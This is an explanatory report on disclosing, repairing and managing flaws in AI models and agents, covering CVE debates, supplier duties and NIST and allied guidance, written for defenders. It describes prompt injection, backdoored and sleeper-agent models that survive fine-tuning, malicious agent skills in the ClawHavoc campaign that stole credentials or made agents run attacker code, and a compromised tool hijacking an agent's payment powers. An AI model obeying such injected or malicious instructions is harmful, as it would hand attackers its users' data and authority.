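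GitLab published another prompt-injection flaw, CVE-2026-96893, on 13 October 2026. The remedy in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* was again an upgrade, to version 19.2.8, 19.3.5, 19.4.2 or later. Another such flaw is what one would expect if developers can close individual routes to a model but cannot remove the weakness that makes those routes dangerous. It doesn't prove that the earlier repair failed, since the two flaws may concern different features.

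Both flaws suited the CVE system because each had a named product, a list of affected versions, a responsible producer and a fix that customers could install.

### Can a model itself have a CVE?

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, as quoted in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), requires an exploitable weakness in software, firmware, hardware or a service, and exploiting it must harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Suppose a bank's AI assistant gives worse advice to customers who write in imperfect English. Nobody has broken in, no data has leaked and the service is running. The fault may be serious, but it does not clearly meet the definition. If an analyst scored it and found no impact on the three properties, its CVSS score would be 0.

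NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should rarely have CVEs. If loading a pickle file runs malicious code, the flaw is in the file format or the framework that loads it, and switching to a safe format removes the risk. If someone tricks a model into revealing training data, the model is doing what it was trained to do, and the application should have limited the queries. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, where the database works correctly and the fault is in the program that passes it the attacker's text.

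NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should get a CVE. Has the model failed at its intended task in a way that violates a security property? And is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it? NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no. A CVE for language models' vulnerability to prompt injection would apply to nearly every AI product, and there would be no patch for owners to install.

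The comparison is weaker than it looks, because prompt injection has no complete fix. Treating it as a flaw in the application therefore makes the application's developer responsible for it, even though the developer can only limit the damage and can't remove the cause.

The test of being specific to one model should also allow for faults shared by a family of models. A shared name for Log4Shell was useful because the flaw affected a vast number of products. A name for a fault found in only one family of models would be useful too, because a company could search for models in that family and replace them.

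A model with tampered weights is the clearest candidate for a CVE. It is a specific file with its own hash, so its users can identify and replace it. NVIDIA accepts that a deliberately backdoored model may warrant this kind of tracking, although it often prefers supply-chain measures such as provenance checks.

MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE Program, also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, a category added in April 2026, takes a broader view than NVIDIA. It treats most weaknesses as potentially insecure behaviour, whether the behaviour comes from code, settings or data. On that view, a model could have a weakness even though its code works as designed. But the category has only four entries:

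- failing to detect or handle inputs designed to make an automated recognition system fail
- failing to check a generative model's output
- failing to neutralise outside text in a prompt
- choosing insecure settings for running a model

None of them specifically covers poisoned training data or a backdoor in the weights. CWE says that it is still difficult to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses they exploit, and that many reported AI vulnerabilities come from mistakes common to most software.

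The CVE Program has leaned towards NVIDIA's position but has not settled the matter. In January 2025, its AI working group told the CVE Board (2025) that a survey on which AI flaws should receive CVEs had produced "surprisingly mixed results". By October, the group had drafted a playbook covering prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The group told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models.

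The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* deals with companies whose AI finds large numbers of flaws in software. It does not decide what counts as a flaw in a model, though news about AI and CVEs can give the impression that the programme has moved further on this question. For example, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who manages CISA's work on the programme, argued in April 2026 that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should be better represented in it (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026)).

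### Separate reports for AI flaws

One response is to use a wider term, such as "flaw", which *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* defines as unexpected model behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. The assistant's worse advice to some customers would count as a flaw if its producer had said it should serve everyone equally well. If the producer had stated no intent, the two sides could argue about whether there was a flaw.

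In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a definition that also covers violations of implicit policies on safety, security or other undesirable effects. They compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI companies, security organisations and public databases, and consulted 49 experts. They found that people reporting a flaw or incident often did not know where to send the report. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. One reporting form had 53 fields, while another had seven.

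Long forms discourage people from reporting, but short ones can leave out details the producer needs. A model may be available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products, with different versions and modes in each. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the version, the means of access and the user's location, yet most reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. The software firm should therefore save these details with any report about the bank's assistant. If the firm used a hosted model, the provider might have changed it by the time someone investigated.

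Some attacks also work on many companies' models. A researcher who finds one may have to complete a separate form for each company, because recipients do not share reports by default. Longpre and colleagues built a system, also called FLARE-AI, with six required questions that can send a single report to several developers and databases. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, can receive these reports through its existing platform. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists review each report and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

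Other proposals would keep more of this work within existing security programmes. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* cites the US government's AI Action Plan, which encourages people to share known AI vulnerabilities through existing channels. It also describes the company's own efforts to prepare the CVE Program for AI. CERT/CC concluded that many of the disclosure challenges it had listed for internet-connected devices also apply to AI, which offers some support for building on experience with other technologies.

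A separate database is useful only if people keep adding to it. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has existed for several years, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted just 40 public vulnerability entries, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. By comparison, the CVE Program published about 129 records a day in 2025. With so few entries in AVID, a company that searched it for the model behind its product and found nothing would have learned little about whether that model had vulnerabilities.

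The two approaches can handle different kinds of flaws. A tampered model file or a flaw in a product is specific enough for a CVE, and existing tools could then search for it. Biased advice, or an attack that works on every model, needs a report that describes the conditions and goes to several companies. FLARE-AI's link to CERT/CC makes this division practical because reporters don't have to decide first which kind of flaw they have found.

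*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) proposes records for coding agents that have more power than their task requires. Each record would compare what the agent was asked to do with what it could do, name someone responsible for the repair, and set a target date. LiteLLM's agents had an overpowered token, so they would have qualified for a record before the October attack. Adding an alert would not have been enough to close it, because LiteLLM would have had to replace the token and show that the agents no longer had the extra powers.

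### What a producer can change

A programmer who repairs ordinary software can usually identify the faulty lines, change them and leave the rest alone. The producer of a faulty model has several options, none of which is as precise:

| Response | What changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | All the weights | Slow and expensive, and the new model may have new faults |
| Fine-tune | Some or all of the existing weights | May suppress the fault only in familiar situations, and may change other behaviour |
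| Filter | The text that enters or leaves the model | The fault remains and reappears when the filter misses it |
| Roll back | The version in use | Brings back faults that the newer version had corrected |
| Withdraw | Whether the model is available | Users lose the service, and downloaded copies remain |

A filter is often the fastest response. If a bank's assistant starts quoting a £12 overdraft fee that the bank has abolished, the bank can block that figure the same afternoon. But a filter that looks only for "£12" would miss "twelve pounds", and it would also block a correct answer about what the fee used to be.

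Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so correcting one output can alter others. If the one-weight model has learned w = 3, it outputs 6 for the input 2 and 15 for the input 5. Its producer decides that the output for 2 should be 8 and fine-tunes the model on that example until w reaches 4. The output for 5 is now 20, which is an error if 15 was correct. Fine-tuning a large model with billions of weights can change one output with much less effect on others, but many behaviours still depend on the same weights. After a repair, the producer therefore has to test what the model previously did well as well as what it did badly.

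The evidence on whether fine-tuning removes a behaviour is mixed. Fine-tuning weakened the preference for one company that Graf and colleagues had planted, but it did not remove Hu and colleagues' backdoor or Anthropic's sleeper agents. So a producer cannot assume that further training has removed a fault just because the fault no longer appears in ordinary use.

Unlearning methods try to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Retraining without that data achieves this directly, if the producer knows which data to leave out and can afford another run. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights, which makes it hard to show that the behaviour has been removed rather than suppressed. Khilar tried to remove a backdoor by resetting weights and failed, which is a reason not to rely on such adjustments.

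Confirming a repair also takes more work. An ordinary bug often appears every time a program receives a certain input, so one test can show that the bug has gone. A model may fail in only a small share of similar conversations. If a repaired assistant still failed once in 1,000 conversations, the chance that 3,000 independent tests would find no failure is:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Finding no failures in 3,000 tests would be fairly strong evidence that the failure rate was below one in 1,000, but only if the tests resemble real conversations. Customers who phrase their questions differently might still encounter the fault regularly.

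### Reporting, stopping and rolling back

The AI profile of the SSDF covers finding and repairing vulnerabilities in its last group of tasks, RV.1 to RV.3. Under RV.1, Booth and colleagues recommend that producers tell a model's users how to report security and performance problems, include model flaws in their disclosure policies, and audit models periodically. Ongoing scans and tests should be mostly automatic, with people involved as needed.

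For the reporting mechanisms in RV.1.1, "users" means the companies that build or buy AI systems, not the bank's customers. But a customer is likely to be the first to notice a wrong fee, and will probably tell the bank. The bank needs a way to recognise such complaints as possible model faults and pass them to the software firm, which can pass them to the base model's producer if necessary.

RV.2.1 (medium priority) is to learn enough about each flaw to plan a response. Booth and colleagues note that this may require deep analysis of a model's inputs and outputs to detect abnormal behaviour. For the wrong fee, the firm would want to know how often the assistant quotes it, which questions prompt it, and whether it comes from the model or from an old document in the bank's database. If it comes from the document, deleting the document may be the only repair needed.

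The most important task in these practices is RV.2.2 (high priority), which covers planning and carrying out the response. Booth and colleagues recommend considering the time and expense of rebuilding a model, but an expensive repair may still be urgent. If retraining would take three months, the bank needs to know whether a filter can contain the fault for that long and what to do if the filter fails.

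They also recommend setting criteria and processes for when to stop using a model or roll back to an earlier version. NIST leaves the criteria to each organisation. The bank might decide to stop the assistant immediately if it reveals one customer's balance to another, and to roll back if an update doubles the rate of wrong answers on a fixed set of questions. If the bank sets these limits in advance, nobody has to negotiate them during an incident, when the people who launched the assistant may be reluctant to switch it off.

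Under the profile, a rollback should include the components around the model. The firm may have rewritten the assistant's standing instructions for the new model, changed its filters and added a tool. The old model might misread the new instructions or use the tool badly. The firm should keep complete working versions of the system, test that it can restore them, and check that doing so does not bring back old passwords or known software flaws. With a hosted model, the firm can restore the previous version only while the provider still offers it.

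One consideration Booth and colleagues list is being ready to stop using a model at any time. The bank would need another way to continue its work until the problem was under control, such as staff to answer urgent questions, and it would have to pay for this backup even when nothing was wrong. If it had dismissed the staff who used to answer these questions, it might keep a faulty assistant running because it had no alternative.

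### Finding the cause

RV.3 concerns the causes of flaws. In ordinary software, an investigator can check the code's history to see when a faulty line appeared and why. For a model, the closest equivalent is to search the training data, if the producer has kept it.

Suppose the wrong overdraft fee did not come from a document. The firm searches the 3,000 staff conversations it used for fine-tuning and finds the old fee in 40 of them. This is a plausible cause, but the base model might also have learned the fee from the web. The firm can correct the 40 conversations, repeat the fine-tuning on a clean copy of the base model and see whether the fault disappears. It could not run this test if it had kept only the finished weights. If the fault remains, only the base model's producer can search the original training data.

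Task RV.3.3 is to look for similar flaws and fix them before anyone reports them. NIST added no AI-specific advice here, although the task is especially useful for models. If the firm used the same 40 conversations to train an assistant for another bank, that assistant probably has the same fault. The firm should find every model trained on the faulty data before it spends weeks perfecting the repair of any one of them.

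### Why repairs don't reach derived models

When the producer of a software library corrects a flaw, a program that uses the library can often replace the old file with the new one. A fine-tuned model usually contains no separate copy of its base model that anyone could replace. Fine-tuning started from the base model's weights and changed them:

fine-tuned weights = base weights + changes from fine-tuning

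If the base model's producer releases corrected weights, the firm's file does not change. The firm could calculate the difference between the old and new base models and add it to its own weights. This is quick, but the fine-tuning changes were suited to the old base, so the combination may behave differently from either model. Repeating the fine-tuning on the corrected base and testing the result is safer, but it requires the firm's fine-tuning data and settings, which the firm may have deleted once the assistant was working.

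Replacing a flawed base model is easier if the firm fine-tuned it with LoRA and kept the small set of added weights in a separate file. The firm can attach that file to the corrected base model, provided the architecture has not changed. It still has to test the combination, because the added weights were trained with the old base.

Other kinds of derived model need their own repairs. Whoever published a compressed copy has to make a new one from the corrected model. A student model that learned from the faulty model's answers may need retraining. Booth and colleagues suggest that producers consider updating their risk analysis for future versions and derivatives after release, but do not call for producers to find or repair other people's derivatives.

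The makers of derived models also have to find out that a repair is needed. At a July forum recorded by the CVE Program (2026), Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat described a similar problem with ordinary software, where inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component with the products that contain it. Listing each component's source in an SBOM as a package URL would help. Tracing flaws is harder for models, whose makers often do not name the base model.

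*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that coordination centres should let organisations subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive reports tagged "Llama 3.3". The software firm could likewise subscribe to its base model's tag and hear of a fault without waiting for the producer to find it. But a subscription only helps if someone still maintains the model. A volunteer who fine-tuned one for a weekend project may have forgotten about it, even though other people still download it.

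## Who is responsible when someone else supplies, hosts or changes the model?

If the base model behind the bank's assistant turns out to be faulty, the company that trained it, the software firm that fine-tuned it and the bank may all have work to do. Only the bank and the software firm have a contract with each other. The company that trained the model put its weights online for anyone to download, and may not know that the bank or the software firm uses it.

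### What a buyer should do about its suppliers

A buyer's main duties under NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-161, 2022) are to know its suppliers, rank them, put requirements in contracts, monitor them and plan for their failure. NIST wrote the guide for technology purchases in general, but they all apply to models.

A buyer starts with an accurate inventory of its suppliers, their contracts and what each one provides. NIST warns that products also arrive outside normal purchasing, such as free software or existing products put to new uses. AI can easily enter a bank this way when a developer downloads an open-weight model, a manager pays for a chatbot with a company card, or the payroll vendor adds an AI feature to software the bank has had for years.

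The buyer then groups suppliers by how critical they are, considering how sensitive the data is and where the product will run. Price is a poor guide to how critical a supplier is, because a free model that can make payments needs more scrutiny than an expensive one that drafts advertisements.

Contracts should set security requirements and extend them to subcontractors. They should also specify how the supplier will report vulnerabilities and incidents, who does what in response, and when the buyer may end the contract because the risk has become unacceptable. For AI, they should also require an SBOM that covers models and datasets.

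After signing, the buyer watches for changes such as a new owner, a product update or a political crisis, as well as changes in its own use of the product. If the bank's assistant first answers general questions and later gains access to account records, NIST would have the bank assess the supplier again, because the supplier now handles more sensitive data.

Finally, buyers should include critical suppliers when they plan and rehearse incident response. NIST lists this among the practices to adopt once the basics are in place, but a bank whose customers depend on an AI assistant should probably start sooner.

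### The eight-country guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, applied supplier management to AI in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations*. It published the guidance in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The guidance covers five groups of components:

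| Component | A main risk | A main mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Poisoning, which is hard to detect in large datasets | Use trusted sources, and quarantine and test outside data |
| Models | Malicious code in the file or hidden changes to the weights | Use safe file formats, and test and approve each version |
| Software | Vulnerable or malicious libraries | Verify and scan packages, keep an SBOM and install security fixes |
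| Infrastructure and hardware | New openings for attackers in the drivers and firmware of AI chips | Accept only signed drivers and firmware, and separate the management network |
| Third-party services | A supplier's poor security, or confusion over who is responsible | Assess and monitor the supplier, and settle responsibilities in the contract |

The agencies list a question for each risk, such as how an organisation makes sure nobody has tampered with its training data. The bank can ask the software firm these questions almost word for word.

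Buyers should also make sure that their suppliers, and those suppliers' own suppliers, report and respond to vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. Suggested contract terms include audit rights, continuity requirements and limits on using the customer's data for training. Without those limits, a provider could train its next model on the bank's conversations, and another customer might be able to extract them.

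According to the Australian Signals Directorate's summary of the changes, the revision added sections on assessing the whole supply chain, updating risk management, quarantining and testing data, and testing a model's performance. It also expanded the advice on trusted sources, monitoring and security tools, but kept most of the structure. Performance testing is probably the most useful addition for buyers, because the bank can test how a model behaves even if the supplier reveals nothing about how it was made.

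The agencies write that fine-tuning, pruning or compressing an acquired model can disrupt some malicious modifications. That may be true of malware hidden in the weights, but the models Anthropic trained as sleeper agents kept their backdoors through further training, so the suggestion needs caution.

### Dividing the work

In a short passage on shared responsibility in the SSDF's AI profile, Booth and colleagues give the example of a model that one organisation produces, a second runs inside its AI system, and others use. They suggest that the acquirer make an agreement with the model producer, the system producer or both, stating who is responsible for each task and how each party will attest to its part.

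Such an agreement is only useful if it gives each task to someone who can do it. That depends on how the bank gets its model:

| Duty | Hosted model | Downloaded open-weight model | Contractor's fine-tuned version of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know what the model learned from | Provider | Producer | Contractor for the added data, producer for the rest |
| Verify and scan the weights | Provider | Bank | Contractor, and the bank if it receives the file |
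| Test behaviour in the bank's own use | Bank | Bank | Contractor and bank |
| Decide when the model changes | Provider, unless the contract gives the bank a say | Bank | Contractor and bank, as the contract provides |
| Correct a fault in the weights | Provider | Producer if it chooses, or the bank through fine-tuning | Contractor, with limited means if the fault is in the base model |
| Limit what the model can do | Bank | Bank | Contractor and bank |

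In every arrangement, the bank can restrict the assistant's access to accounts, but it relies on others for information about the original training data. A contract can require them to answer the bank's questions about the data, but the bank would still be unable to check every answer.

The bank may regard the software firm as the supplier of the whole model, although the firm knows little more about the base model than the bank does. NIST's advice to extend requirements to subcontractors does not cover the base model's producer, because the producer of a free model is not a subcontractor. The contract should therefore specify whether the firm must deal with faults that come from the base model. It should also require the firm to give the bank copies of the fine-tuned weights, the added data and the training settings, so that another contractor could take over if the firm went out of business.

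### When a hosted model changes overnight

Suppose the bank uses a hosted model and tests the assistant on Friday. Over the weekend, the provider replaces the model with one that does better on most benchmarks but sometimes fails to call the balance tool. On Monday the assistant starts giving balances it hasn't looked up, and the bank has no change in its own records to investigate.

PS.4, the practice on updates in the draft of SSDF 1.2, addresses this kind of disruption. Booth and colleagues want producers to deliver reliable updates, "preferably allowing customers to control any updates" to the software and its configuration. The practice has four tasks, most of which make sense for a hosted model:

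- PS.4.1 is to test every release thoroughly, including in settings like the customers' own. A model provider cannot recreate every customer's instructions and tools, so it should offer early access and let the bank run its own tests.
- PS.4.2 is to release updates in stages. The bank could move its internal helpdesk to the new model first, and the customer assistant a month later.
- PS.4.3 is to make it possible to roll back. For a hosted model, this means that the provider has to keep the old version running, which ties up expensive computers.
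- PS.4.4 is to keep the delivery system reliable. A hosted model's customers download nothing, so the provider's main concern is switching them between versions without an interruption.

The word "preferably" gives providers plenty of discretion, and a provider could also argue that a hosted service has no software package for the customer to control. But the stated aim of PS.4 is to help customers maintain their operations, so it is meant to prevent what happened to the bank on Monday morning.

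Providers have a fair argument for keeping control, because if customers could refuse every update, some would stay on a model with a known flaw for years. Booth and colleagues recognise this danger, and one of their examples for PS.4.3 is to block unauthorised rollbacks to vulnerable versions. A reasonable contract might let the bank delay ordinary updates for up to, say, six months, but let the provider make urgent security fixes immediately if it tells the bank. The contract should count changes to the provider's filters and standing instructions as updates, because they can alter the assistant's behaviour without any change to the weights.

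For a hosted model, the registry of approved versions that the eight-country guidance recommends works only if the provider gives each version its own name and leaves it alone. Otherwise the bank has to look for changes by testing the assistant regularly, and small changes are hard to see. Suppose the assistant normally answers 95% of questions correctly, and staff check a new random sample of 500 answers every week. The standard deviation of the weekly score is:

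√(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 500) ≈ 1 percentage point

Scores between about 93% and 97% would be normal, so the bank could easily overlook a real fall to 93% for several weeks. Checking 5,000 answers would narrow the normal range to about 94.4–95.6%, but staff would have to read ten times as many. Advance notice from the provider would take much less work.

### When nobody owes a repair

The user of a downloaded open-weight model has all the control over updates that PS.4 could offer, but the producer may never release one. It may have moved on to its next model, or be one volunteer who has lost interest. Free licences usually disclaim any duty to fix faults.

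The AI profile does little to fill this gap. Task PO.1.3 is to communicate security requirements to third parties that provide commercial components, which leaves out most producers of free models. Under PW.4.4, organisations verify every component they acquire, including open-source ones, so the work of checking a free model falls to whoever downloads it. That is fair to the volunteer, who promised nothing, but it weakens one of the reasons Booth and colleagues give for reusing software, that someone has already checked its security, because perhaps nobody has checked the free model.

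The bank can pay someone to take on the duty. Its contract with the software firm could require the firm to follow reports about the base model and to replace the model within a set time if a serious fault appears. The firm would charge more, because it would have to keep its fine-tuning data and have a second base model tested and ready. The bank could also rent the same open-weight model from a hosting company that offers support. It should ask what the support includes, since a host that did not train the model may only be able to filter the model's answers or take it offline.

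One advantage of open weights is that the bank's copy keeps working if the producer disappears. If the fault is tolerable, the bank can take its time choosing a replacement.

### Agents that choose their own tools

An AI agent may pick some of a system's components while it works, but inventories and contracts are based on the assumption that someone picks each one before the system runs. The agent can call tools, reach outside services through connectors, and load skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of task.

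The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from five countries issued in May, describes several risks from third-party tools. Attackers can publish a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate one, or a very similar name. Agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so an attacker can make a malicious tool more likely to be chosen by describing it persuasively. A tool may also load new packages while it runs, including unchecked ones.

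In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's powers to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every step. Buyers should rank each tool's risk by the most powerful agent that uses it, because this tool would have seemed low-risk if judged by its own purpose.

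### The ClawHavoc campaign

ClawHub is the main skill marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI agent system. On 1 February 2026, the company Koi Security disclosed that attackers had uploaded many malicious skills to it, in a campaign known as ClawHavoc. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a second security team had traced at least 1,184 of these skills to 12 accounts by 5 February, one of which had published 677. The skills stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallet data and keys that give access to servers and AI models.

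The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings. Publishing a skill took only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old. ClawHub did not verify who its publishers were, so users had no good way to tell the attackers' 12 accounts from honest newcomers.

*SkillGate* (2026) reports that the 1,184 skills were roughly 20% of those listed, while *SKILLLITE* (2026) gives the same percentage for just over 800. These figures imply totals of about 5,900 and 4,000 skills, so they may come from different days in a fast-growing marketplace. By 20 April, ClawHub had 66,157 skills. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed that 627 were malicious, just under 1%. The true number could be higher, because the researchers reviewed only the 2,473 skills their scanner had flagged.

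Registries' own checks miss many malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed ones in three registries that claimed to have security checks, including ClawHub. Registries do seem to act once they know about a malicious skill. They removed all 157 identified in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) after they were reported. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 from April were still identifiable in ClawHub's records, all with a warning label.

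Removing a skill from a marketplace does not remove it from users' machines. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes a skill called project-init that made the agent fetch and run the attacker's code at the start of every later session, even if the user never used the skill again. The bank would need its own record of which agents had loaded the skill.

Most of the 703 malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* were ordinary supply-chain abuse in a new setting, so familiar defences should help. The law firm Reed Smith summarises the May guidance as telling organisations to keep a registry of trusted third-party components and use only those. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to validate third-party tools, give agents the fewest permissions they need and require human approval for high-impact actions.

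An approved list would have kept out the ClawHavoc skills unless a reviewer mistakenly approved one of the imitations. It would also prevent an agent from finding new tools for unexpected tasks. That ability is part of the appeal of agents, but a bank can probably accept losing it. The list should include a hash of each skill, so that a changed file needs fresh approval. Hashing does not work for a connector that another company runs, because the bank has no file to hash and the company can change the service at any time. The bank then has to rely on the contract and on restricting what the connector can reach.

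### Many suppliers, one model

NIST advises buyers to check whether they rely too heavily on a single source and to consider how concentrated a market is. With AI, such reliance is easy to miss in an inventory. The bank may buy its customer assistant, fraud alerts and recruitment software from three vendors that all send their text to the same hosted model. The bank should ask every vendor which model it uses and who runs that model.

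A backup from a second vendor may be worth much less than it seems. Suppose each vendor's service is down on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both are down together on this share of days:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

If two vendors are each down on 1% of days and fail independently, both will be down on the same day about once in 27 years. But if every failure comes from a model provider that both vendors use, they are down together on 1% of days, or nearly four days a year. A poisoned or badly updated model would also affect both at once. Choosing two models with different names does not always prevent this, because one may be built from the other.

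Relying on a few large providers also has advantages. They can afford better security than most of their customers, and they can fix a hosted model for everyone at once. Keeping a second model ready is expensive, because the bank must adapt its instructions and filters to that model and repeat its tests. The bank could reasonably pay for this only where an interruption would do serious harm.

### Buyers too small to insist

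The eight-country guidance is written for government and large organisations. A credit union with 40 employees cannot expect a global model provider to grant it audit rights or list the training data. It can only accept the provider's standard terms or not use the model. Advice to demand evidence may not help such a buyer, because the provider may not answer its questionnaires.

NIST partly answers this objection by matching the evidence to how critical the product is. Acceptable evidence ranges from the supplier's own attestation to certificates, outside assessments and site visits. An attestation may be enough for a tool that drafts newsletters. But a payment system is just as critical when its buyer is small, and a general security certificate gives the credit union little evidence about whether the training data was poisoned.

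Small buyers can also act together. NIST suggests using shared services to assess suppliers and exchanging information with peers. For example, fifty credit unions could split the cost of assessing a provider and negotiate one set of terms. They would have more influence together than any would have alone, though the provider could still refuse their terms.

If the provider refuses, the credit union can still decide what to use the model for. It might let the assistant explain opening hours and account types without giving it access to customers' records until a provider offers better terms.

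## How do standards bodies connect AI guidance to their existing standards?

The bank almost certainly had a security programme before it had an AI assistant. Its staff maintain a set of controls, auditors check them, and its contracts cite older standards by number. If standards bodies wrote their AI rules from scratch, the bank would have to work out for itself which ones it already met. They have therefore tied much of their AI guidance to older documents, in four ways:

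- A profile keeps an existing framework and adds notes for one kind of use.
- An overlay selects controls from an existing catalogue and adjusts them.
- A new standard has its own requirements but cites older documents.
- A crosswalk gives no advice of its own. It matches items in one document with items in another.

### A profile of the Cybersecurity Framework

NIST's AI profile of the SSDF covers development. NIST also has a draft AI profile of its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), a voluntary guide to managing cybersecurity throughout an organisation. CSF 2.0 groups 106 outcomes, called subcategories, under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The code GV.SC-01, for example, refers to the first outcome in Govern's supply-chain category.

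In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) look at these outcomes from three angles: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. They propose a priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational) for each outcome from each angle, and add any considerations specific to AI. They call the ratings subjective and stress that "foundational" does not mean low priority.

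The entry for GV.SC-01 shows how the draft adds to the framework. The last three rows cover only the first angle, securing AI systems.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Outcome, unchanged from the CSF | The organisation has an agreed programme, strategy and policies for supply-chain risk |
| General considerations | Understand where AI components such as libraries, data and hardware come from, and what vulnerabilities they may bring |
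| SP 800-53 controls | PM-30, SR-02 and SR-03 |
| Priority | 2 (moderate) |
| AI considerations | Give the origin of data as much weight as that of software and hardware. Treat all training data and all inputs in use as part of the supply chain |
| Other references | Include OWASP's list of risks for language models and NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI |

The advice on the origin of data is sound, but the advice on inputs is very broad. Taken literally, it treats every customer who types a question as a supplier. The bank can assess whoever provides documents for the assistant's database, but it cannot assess every customer, so for customers' questions it has to rely on limiting what the assistant can do.

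For seven of the ten supply-chain outcomes, the draft's advice on securing AI systems begins with "Standard cybersecurity practices apply", sometimes followed by a reason the outcome matters. The other three entries are mostly about where data came from, how seriously to take it, and how open a supplier is about it. So Megas and colleagues think supplier management largely carries over to AI. They base this on published work, expert opinion and workshops, not on tests of what happens when organisations follow the advice.

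The phrase can also make the work look smaller than it is. For example, one of the seven outcomes concerns security requirements in contracts. The bank may write contracts the same way as before, but it still needs clauses that an ordinary software contract lacks, such as one giving it a say in when a hosted model changes.

The references are the draft's weakest part. Megas and colleagues copied the SP 800-53 controls from an existing general crosswalk, so the controls beside each outcome are the same ones a non-AI system would get. OWASP's item on supply chains appears beside nearly every supply-chain outcome, but also beside GV.OC-01, which is about understanding the organisation's mission. Some entries cite a NIST blog post about a workshop on the profile. Megas and colleagues describe the references as examples and ask readers for better ones.

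NIST received more than 1,400 comments during a January 2026 workshop and the public comment period, according to its account of the workshop. Participants asked for more examples involving AI agents, a machine-readable format, and attention to signing and bills of materials for AI. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. In November 2026, the project's page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

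### An overlay of existing controls

The CSF describes outcomes, while the controls in SP 800-53 describe safeguards in more detail. The main reason for reusing these controls, according to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, is that many organisations already apply them and have procedures for planning and assessing them. An overlay can change a control's wording, add guidance for one kind of system, or set a value that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan.

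NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of its first AI overlay in January. It covers predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies instead of writing text. The outline's examples are predicting when machines will fail and screening job applicants. The bank might use such a model to decide whom to lend to. An overlay for generative AI, which would cover the bank's assistant, was to follow.

NIST develops the overlay in three steps:

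1. Match the attacks and defences in its taxonomy of attacks on AI, AI 100-2, to controls in SP 800-53.
2. Identify the controls that the organisation should already have.
3. Adjust the selected controls to the kind of AI system.

For example, the overlay's added discussion of AC-06, the control on least privilege, applies the principle to models and training pipelines as well as to users. It suggests giving each pipeline, each service that runs a model and each monitoring agent its own identity, and limiting service accounts to particular datasets and models. If a pipeline retrains the bank's lending model every month, the pipeline's account could then read the loan records but not change the model currently in use.

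RA-05 covers scanning for vulnerabilities. The original control lets each organisation decide how often to scan, while NIST's overlay proposes scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. The overlay's discussion says that organisations should consider adapting their tools to AI libraries and model files, but does not explain how to find a backdoor in a model. An organisation could therefore follow this schedule with a tool that cannot detect backdoors.

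Each entry also lists the attacks it addresses, but only by number (011 and 013 for AC-06, 024 and 026 for RA-05), so readers have to look them up in the taxonomy. The outline doesn't explain how the control would hinder each attack. That explanation would help the bank judge whether another safeguard would serve the same purpose.

The outline covers 11 controls in detail. NIST added discussion to all of them and filled in a blank for one, but did not change the requirement in any. This is some evidence that the old controls are general enough for AI, but it is limited because NIST chose the 11 as illustrations and invited suggestions for controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

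Reuse can also extend a comparison to systems it doesn't fit. In the entry on detecting unauthorised commands, NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". That is reasonable for sensor readings, which have a fixed form. In an overlay for language models, the same sentence would encourage readers to believe that prompt injection has a similar fix, a belief that David C of the UK's NCSC considers dangerous.

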